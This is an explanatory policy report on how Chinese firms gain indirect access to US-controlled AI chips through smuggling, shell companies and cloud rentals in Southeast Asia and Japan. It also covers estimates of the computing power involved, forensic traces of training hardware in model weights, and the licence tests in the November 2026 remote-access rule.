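# Verifying Data Centres and Controlling GPU Access to Stop Indirect Chip Transfers to Chinese Firms

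## What the rules control and how Chinese firms get chips indirectly

US export controls determine who outside the United States may obtain the most powerful AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Sellers have needed a licence to send these chips to China since October 2022, and to send them to a Chinese company's offices almost anywhere else since late 2023. Chinese companies have still gained the use of large numbers of these chips. Smugglers carried some into China, and companies with obscure owners bought others. Chinese customers also rent computing power over the internet from chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan.

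An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in training an AI model. The usual kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia designs the GPUs in nearly every case below. A server is a computer that holds the chips, often eight to a machine. Nvidia's newer systems join 72 chips in one cabinet, or rack. A data centre is a building that supplies servers with power, cooling and network connections. A cloud provider owns or leases servers in data centres and rents them to customers, who use them remotely.

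The number of chips matters because a developer trains a large model by splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. With too few chips, training takes impractically long. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judged that this was enough to adapt an existing advanced model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

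### The controls and their history

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EAR list advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, by performance. Anyone who exports a listed item needs a licence if the rules restrict the destination, user or intended use. Licence requirements can still apply after the item leaves the US. A Malaysian company that resells a listed server to a buyer in another country is "reexporting" it under US law and may need a licence. It may also need one to transfer the server to a new user inside Malaysia.

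The rules measure a chip's performance by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, according to the National Law Review (2026). Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so a rack of 72 B200s totals about 2,592,000.

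The user restriction covers any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The EAR lists the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. This report calls a company covered by the restriction a restricted-country company. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is one, wherever it keeps its servers.

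The first controls, of 7 October 2022, covered chips above a limit on both computing power and data-transfer speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) tightened the thresholds and extended the licence requirement to companies from restricted countries operating outside China. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, which stayed under the new limits, but the Commerce Department restricted that too for a few months in 2025. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the amounts many countries could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025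 to comply. That month BIS, now under the Trump administration, told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and left the older controls in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, published at the time.

Nothing replaced the AI Diffusion Rule for eighteen months. During that time, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and set the first express limit on renting chips to restricted-country companies, at 12 million aggregate TPP. The new rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules used "artificial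 intelligence" because an executive order changed the term, but the legal meaning is the same.

### Who handles a server, and what each can see

A server passes through several companies between the chip's designer and the final user, and one company often fills two or three roles in this chain.

| Party | What it handles | What it can see | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sells chips to server builders and some large buyers | The builder, and the named end customer on big orders | Where the server goes after delivery |
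| Server builder | Assembles servers and ships them | The purchase order, delivery address and end-user certificate | Whether the buyer keeps the servers |
| Distributor or reseller | Buys servers and sells them on | Its own supplier and its own buyer | Every later sale |
| Freight company | Moves the boxes | Addresses and declared contents | A false label, or a false buyer |
| Data centre operator | Provides space, power and cooling | The racks, the lease and the electricity use | Who uses a tenant's servers over the network |
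| Cloud provider, often the operator's tenant | Owns the servers and rents out their time | The account holder, payments and amount of use | Who owns the customer, and what the customer is computing |
| Cloud customer, or sub-tenant | Runs the work, and may resell time | Its own work and its own clients | Where the servers came from |

Data centre operators and cloud providers can be separate companies. In a co-location data centre, tenants install their own servers, and the operator may know little about them beyond the rent and the power bill. Tan noted that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

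### Smuggling through resellers

In the largest prosecution for server smuggling to date, US prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert American-built servers to China, as the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Two of the men worked for the server builder, which Fortune (2026) identified as Supermicro; prosecutors did not charge the company. The third was an outside broker.

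According to prosecutors, the two insiders arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The builder assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

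The builder's compliance staff had paperwork naming Company-1 as the end user, but Company-1's executives and the defendants had falsified it. The real servers had already left when the staff came to audit them in August 2025, so the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. They later staged some of these for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

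Much of the trade moves in smaller shipments. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes shell companies that buy modest lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is near the price of a single eight-chip server. A resale that small can happen without the chip maker or the server builder knowing.

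Once controlled chips are in China, sellers have less to hide. Selling them there breaks no Chinese law, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The study's median estimate of smuggled computing power is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips through suppliers without credentials, as items in much larger contracts.

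### Buying through a foreign affiliate or shell company

A Chinese buyer can also put another company's name on the order. The chips may then be smuggled into China or stay abroad under the control of a firm whose ownership is unclear.

The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy controlled chips through Thailand. In October 2023, prosecutors say, one defendant claimed to act for a Thai company and ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, from a Californian hardware firm for about $170 million. He allegedly signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

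The signed certificate had raised no alarm, but the seller's staff grew suspicious when the defendant asked them to copy two associates into emails about a compliance review. They noticed that one associate ran a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February 2024 the chip maker did its own check beyond its direct customer and could not verify the end user in Thailand. The email and the chip maker's check stopped the sale. A second attempt, for 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company, also failed.

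Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a harder case because it is a real business with data centre space. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, reported that a previous owner sold it to a Singaporean shell company in November 2023, and that it became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days later. It held $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. C4ADS, citing press reports, put its imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion, about 800 times as much, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware reported that BIS officials who visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 found servers that should have been running still sealed in shipping crates. The crates may have an innocent explanation, such as a building that was not ready, but the source of the money is harder to explain. The US government has been investigating both the company's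 ownership and possible smuggling.

The affiliate can even be in the United States. Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, is partly or wholly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes Aivres as a renamed Inspur subsidiary. The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's summary. In either case, Aivres could buy chips in the United States because, as Tan explained, a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The controls apply when Aivres ships a server abroad.

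### Renting in a host country

Aivres also supplied the hardware for the best-documented rental. It bought chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks, for about $100 million, to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company that had already lined up INF Tech as its customer. The racks went into a data centre in Jakarta and stayed there, and INF Tech's engineers in Shanghai sent them work over the internet. The computing power went to China but the chips did not, so PC Gamer's description of the chips making "their way to China" is misleading, though common in accounts of such deals. An inspector counting the racks in Jakarta would have found all of them in the right place and with the right owner.

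The 32 racks hold 2,304 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit in the new rule. Tan cited the INF Tech deal to support the argument that individual renters may be too small to matter much, but other deals are far larger. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. In March 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was working with the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. That hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was then operating with about $100 million worth of hardware, and its supplier was Aivres.

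In these examples the provider knows who the customer is, but it may not know whether the customer is an intermediary. A cloud provider might rent to a firm in a third country that then trains a model for a Chinese company, which would not appear in the provider's accounts. The remote-access rule covers that arrangement if the chip's exporter has reason to know of it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A customer can also hide behind a shell company, mask its internet address, or spread one training job over several data centres so that no single provider sees its full size.

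Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States, and the text of the new rule does not cover data centres there. Tan thought they probably do so less, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

### What was illegal before November 2026

It was always illegal under US law to send a controlled chip to China without the required licence, however many companies the chip passed through first. The main charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison. Lying about the buyer was also illegal. From November 2023, it was illegal to sell controlled chips without a licence to an overseas subsidiary of a company from a restricted country, even if the subsidiary bought them honestly under its own name.

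Renting was different because no chip changed hands. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the position of Chinese renters "less settled" than that of Chinese buyers. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, which the rules already restricted. Ordinary commercial rental continued openly. Lawyers told reporters that the INF Tech deal was legal, and as late as May 2026 Tan called such arrangements "perfectly legal".

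BIS now maintains, in its remote-access rule, that the 2023 control always covered chips exported for a data centre where a company from a restricted country was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats this claim as contestable. If BIS is right, the INF Tech deal may have needed a licence from the start, depending on how much other computing capacity the Jakarta data centre had.

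## Estimate how much computing power is escaping

Nobody has a count of the computing power that Chinese companies obtain indirectly, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud providers do not publish their customer lists. Analysts estimate it from court records, sellers' advertisements, customs statistics and data centre construction. A regulator can use the estimates to decide where to send inspectors first, provided it knows what each one measures. For example, Epoch AI's April 2026 study covers only chips brought into China, while the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also counted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

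### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures are often wrongly reported as numbers of chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in eight-bit operations per second, and a newer B200 counts as more than two. In actual chips, the median is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to about 1.09 million. The gap between the two measures is widening as smugglers switch to newer hardware. Epoch's median for 2024 was 169,000 chips with the power of 159,000 H100s, because some were older, slower models. For 2025 it was 280,000 chips with the power of 480,000 H100s.

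Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the quantity smuggled twice, once from the supply end and once from the buyer end.

For the diversion end, Epoch compiled a database of allegations from indictments and investigative reporting, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nine-tenths of that total. Epoch reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered schemes. Its central assumption was that a quarter of all diversion is detected. It had no direct evidence for this rate, so it drew on studies of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Drug smuggling seemed a worse comparison because catching a repeat fraudster also exposes earlier shipments.

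Epoch estimated resales by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Newspaper reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in the summer of 2024. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with typical sales of 204 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market and arrange their own smuggling. The approach came from CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock those sellers advertised implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

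Epoch combined these inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The estimate based on diversion had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate based on resale had a median of 700,000. Epoch then averaged the two, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging also narrowed the range, which is fair if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. However, five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

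### What happens when one input doubles

The detection rate affects the diversion estimate more than any other input, and a simplified version of Epoch's calculation shows how much. The allegations cover 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoint of each range leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch's typical 20% discount for inaccurate reporting reduces to about 152,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the estimated total.

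| Share of diversion that comes to light | Estimated total diverted to China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 25% (Epoch's median) | 610,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The estimate in the 25% row is a little above Epoch's 530,000 because the simulation draws from whole distributions, not midpoints. Doubling the detection rate from 25% to 50% halves the estimate. The 10% and 80% rows nearly reproduce Epoch's published range for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of that range comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. The main text of Epoch's study gives 10–80% as the plausible range for that rate, but a footnote gives 10–60%.

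The resale estimate does not depend on the detection rate, so including it reduces the effect of an error in that rate on the combined figure. If the two estimates had equal weight, doubling the rate would lower the combined figure from about 650,000 to 500,000. With Epoch's weights, it would fall somewhat further.

Customs data provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce this gap, since the seller has a reason to hide the shipment and the Chinese importer does not. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though ordinary servers or goods routed through a third port could explain part of it.

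Documented transactions alone give a far smaller estimate. Besides the $13.4 million of shipments described earlier, C4ADS found that Chinese institutions bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The two sums together are less than 1% of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone. Public records help identify particular companies but are a poor guide to the total.

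### Rented computing power

The Institute for Progress estimated China's computing power by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, the institute put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million accessed remotely, and 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million accessed remotely. The remote share would therefore rise from 22% to 32%.

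For that to happen, rented capacity must nearly triple in a year and provide over 40% of China's growth in computing power. The extra 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be roughly 790,000 B200s, or 22 projects the size of the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia. Demand on that scale existed. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s, which match the H100 in eight-bit speed, into their own data centres in Southeast Asia, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The Institute also published its forecast with a call for tighter limits on remote access, which BIS has since imposed, so the 2027 figure is best read as a projection of what would have happened without them.

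Other estimates of renting differ widely. ChinaTalk put remote access at more than a third of China's computing power in April 2026 and at about a fifth in November, after building a new model. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts with the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers hold and subtracts what American AI developers rent. The top of the range is about twice the Institute's figure for all of China's computing power, so it is a limit on what is physically possible and a poor guide to what is likely.

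An analyst can also estimate China's computing power from how much its AI companies use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted China's supply of chips in April at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million for their known work. The two totals are close, but the second depends on how busy the chips are assumed to be. Changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000, so an error of five points would shift it by a third.

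### Traces in the models themselves

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, examined models that Chinese companies publish. In a report dated 12 November 2026, he concluded that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software fills them with random-looking starting values, and training then changes most of them. A few starting values survive, such as those in weights reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data. The values come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same initial number, called the seed. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff) explains that the software divides the work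 of generating them among the chip's processing units, and the number of workers determines where each value lands. For example, the worker that fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 workers would fill positions 1, 41 and 81 if there were 40. The H100 generation has 132 processing units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the arrangement of the surviving values points to a type of chip.

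DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then tried the best matches on real hardware. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An H100 reproduced the surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3, and neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *SeedPrints* that random starting values leave a lasting mark on a trained model, although they were not trying to identify chips.

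AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same arrangements if half of its computing units are switched off. DePue excluded it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently, and the surviving values matched Nvidia's results. He considered AMD very unlikely for the other five models. Whether the chips were AMD's or Nvidia's matters less because the MI300X also needs a licence for China.

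The evidence is therefore strong for the type of chip that created the starting values, but a developer can create them on one system and train on another. A later model can also inherit the trace, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro did from Kimi K3, so six models do not necessarily mean six separate training runs. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes DePue's group as writing that the trace "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training".

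The trace also cannot show where the chip was or who owned it. A smuggled B300 in China and a rented one in Malaysia would leave identical values, though only the first was clearly illegal when these companies trained their models. Evidence of smuggling or renting has to come from other sources. In February a US official said DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had both acquired Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand.

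The trace is also a poor measure of quantity. DePue estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, though the number could be anywhere from 250 to 4,500. Even 4,500 chips would be under 2% of Epoch's median estimate of smuggling, so the result is consistent with almost any of the totals above.

The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies. Nvidia had earlier called reports that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells "far-fetched", though not in response to DePue. Critics have focused on how much outsiders can check. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, DePue's public code contained data for only five sets of weights, leaving out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. DePue said senior researchers at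 OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but he did not name them.

A developer that wants to avoid detection can keep its weights private or overwrite the surviving values. The US official quoted by Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove such indicators, and DePue found no signature in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash model. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a company did not use Blackwells.

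### Where to put the checks

The best estimates of smuggling and renting are of a similar order of magnitude, at about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and about 1 million rented in 2026. It is unclear from these figures which is larger, because the dates differ and some chips may be rented through intermediaries that no analyst has identified.

Renting probably matters more than smuggling for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips make up a third of the Chinese computing power that can be used to train them. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites industry insiders who said that the clusters China has built from smuggled hardware fall far short of its training needs. Rented capacity is also easier to find. About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in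 three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. A small team could start by checking who the customers at those three sites are and what they run.

According to a rough estimate from ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would, by the end of 2028, delay the growth of China's most advanced computing capacity by a little over a month. Raising the share stopped from 40% to 80% would therefore add more than four months of delay.

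Countering smuggling requires checks on buyers before shipment and on hardware after delivery. Known cases are concentrated in Supermicro and Megaspeed, which suggests starting with companies whose orders are very large for their size, although large schemes may dominate the known cases only because they are easier to discover. Smaller shipments still matter for military use, since C4ADS reported that some of the Chinese institutions buying restricted chips had ties to the defence and intelligence sectors.

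A regulator cannot treat smuggling and leasing separately for long, because buyers switch between them. More Chinese companies turned to leasing after Nvidia more than halved its list of authorised Asian buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Restricting leases could send them back to smugglers, who have a strong incentive to supply them because B300 equipment that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere recently fetched $2.8 million in China.

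## Decide which data centres need a licence

The remote-access rule contains two licence requirements. Section 744.24 of the EAR applies worldwide and depends on who uses a data centre's computing power. An amendment to section 742.6 applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and covers controlled chips sent there for almost any user. A supplier has to check both, because a site can need a licence under either one.

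### The test in section 744.24

A company needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre abroad if it has knowledge that the data centre gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Computing power that only runs commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt. The requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country, so a chip maker, a Taiwanese server builder and a Malaysian reseller must each apply the test to their own sale.

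The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a processor. The rule still applies to chips in a server assembled abroad. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a reseller cannot use this exemption if it knows of a prohibited use.

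The decision depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the sale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a supplier ignores warning signs. Suppliers must therefore find out how a data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

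The users that matter for licensing are companies from restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Macau and 24 countries as restricted, including Cambodia, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Zimbabwe.

The computing power can also reach a restricted-country company through an intermediary. According to BIS's explanatory preamble, the test covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. Read literally, the last category is broad enough to include a European developer that runs its model on rented chips in Thailand and sells access to a Chinese retailer. It is unclear whether all the capacity the developer rents would count towards the 12 million, or only the part that serves the retailer.

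### What 12 million TPP means in practice

The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP gives a more exact figure.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips a provider can rent out without crossing the line | Eight-chip servers needed to cross it | Power those servers use at full load |
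|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 95 | About 1 megawatt |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 | About 0.6 megawatts |

The power figures assume 10.2 kilowatts for an H100 server and 14.3 kilowatts for a B200 server, the maximums in Nvidia's specifications. Cooling might add a third to these figures. Four racks of 72 B200s stay below the limit, and a fifth crosses it.

This is a small amount of equipment for a modern data centre. Malaysia's 117 approved projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), or an average of about 200 megawatts each. A customer at the limit would use less than 1% of an average project's power, so an operator could not rely on the electricity bill to spot such a customer.

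DePue estimated that training DeepSeek-V4-Flash took six to eight weeks on 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips. The same work would take roughly 18 to 36 weeks on 333 similar chips, so the limit would slow a project like that but not prevent it.

The threshold depends on capacity, not on how long the chips are rented. As written, a Chinese company would exceed it by renting 400 B200s for one afternoon but not by renting 300 for a year.

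A site below the threshold may still need a licence. BIS maintains that an older control, section 744.23, has required one since 2023 when a restricted-country company is the main remote user of a data centre. If that reading is right, a small site that rents all of its 300 B200s to one Chinese company needs a licence even though it is under 12 million. Its application might also be less likely to succeed than a larger site's, because BIS generally presumes it will refuse sales to restricted-country companies but reviews section 744.24 applications case by case.

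### One site or several

BIS counts the capacity that restricted-country companies can use at a single data centre or across "linked data centres". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. As the firm describes it, the definition does not require common ownership.

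Suppose a provider has 1,000 B200s at each of three sites, in Osaka, Johor and Jakarta. At each site it rents 200, or 7.2 million TPP, to restricted-country companies. These companies use only a fifth of each site, so the older control on main users does not apply.

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP that counts | Licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites not linked | 7.2 million at each | No |
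| Osaka and Johor linked, Jakarta separate | 14.4 million and 7.2 million | Yes, for Osaka and Johor |
| All three linked, one Chinese customer | 21.6 million | Yes |
| All three linked, a different Chinese customer at each | 21.6 million, or 7.2 million per customer | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the rule does not settle whether a provider must add separate customers together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Some law firms summarise the threshold as access for "a company" and others as access for "companies". Katten advises tracking the total for each customer group across linked sites. A cautious provider would also keep a total for all its restricted-country customers, since BIS could decide that they must be counted together.

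Deciding whether two sites are linked can be just as hard. Many cloud providers let a customer use one account to start jobs at any site, so the sites share customers and perhaps stored data, but no single job runs across two of them. Katten's summary joins the definition's three functions with "or", while Morrison Foerster's uses "and". Under Katten's version, copying backups between sites might be enough to link them.

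A provider can lawfully stay below the licence threshold by keeping its sites separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves customers from restricted countries from the rest. Separating them makes the capacity less useful for training large models.

Customers can also split their demand among providers. Four unrelated providers could each rent 300 B200s to the same Chinese company, giving it 1,200 chips and 43.2 million TPP, and none of them would cross the threshold. If the customer then connected the four sites with its own software, the sites might count as linked, but the providers would have no easy way to know.

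### Changes after delivery

The test still applies after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs its own licence even if no server moves. For example, a provider in Osaka might buy 1,000 B200s for Japanese clients and rent 400 of them to a Chinese company a year later. Those 400 have an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million, so the provider would need a licence before the rental began. BIS's legal power to require this is disputed.

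A provider can also start to need a licence without signing a new customer. An existing Chinese customer might expand from 300 chips to 340, or a Chinese group might buy a Singaporean customer. A check at the time of delivery would miss both changes.

BIS therefore requires a company that ships controlled chips without a licence to warn the recipient that it will need BIS authorisation if it later exceeds the threshold, and that it must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The supplier must keep a record of the notice, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). This makes it harder for a data centre to claim later that it did not know the rule.

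Who must apply is less clear when the building and the servers have different owners. WilmerHale reads the requirement as covering anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. The obvious applicant is the tenant that owns the servers and rents out computing time on them. YTL Power, a Malaysian company that provides space, power and cooling in Johor, says the rule does not affect these co-location services, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The New York Times had reported that a Megaspeed subsidiary ran Nvidia chips at a YTL site for Alibaba. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

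BIS can also impose a licence requirement directly under an "is informed" provision. It can notify a company, by letter or by amending the EAR, that particular items need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that they will go to a prohibited data centre use. This is useful when BIS has intelligence that the supplier could not have found.

### Applying, and the February deadline

The EAR's "licence exceptions" are standing permissions to ship without applying for a licence. None is available under section 744.24 unless BIS provides otherwise, so a supplier that meets the test has to apply. BIS reviews these applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or refusal. It generally presumes it will refuse when Chinese companies want to buy the chips, so its policy is more lenient when they rent the same chips in a host country.

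Nobody outside the government knows how much more lenient case-by-case review will be, because BIS has not said what it will consider. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) interprets case-by-case review to mean that BIS will be open to issuing licences, but lists the review factors among the rule's unresolved questions.

Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule's publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. An application still pending on that day does not meet the deadline. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that it includes anything over 12 million TPP.

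A provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS has not explained what these would be, or what happens to a provider that applies in time and receives no answer.

If a Chinese company uses more than half of an existing provider's site, the provider's application will disclose an arrangement that BIS believes has been illegal since 2023. BIS is asking companies in that position to report themselves. Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer first.

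The 90-day delay applies only to these existing services. The new requirements have applied to new shipments since 19 November, although Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that they would take effect after 90 days. Shipments already on their way that day can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 19 December.

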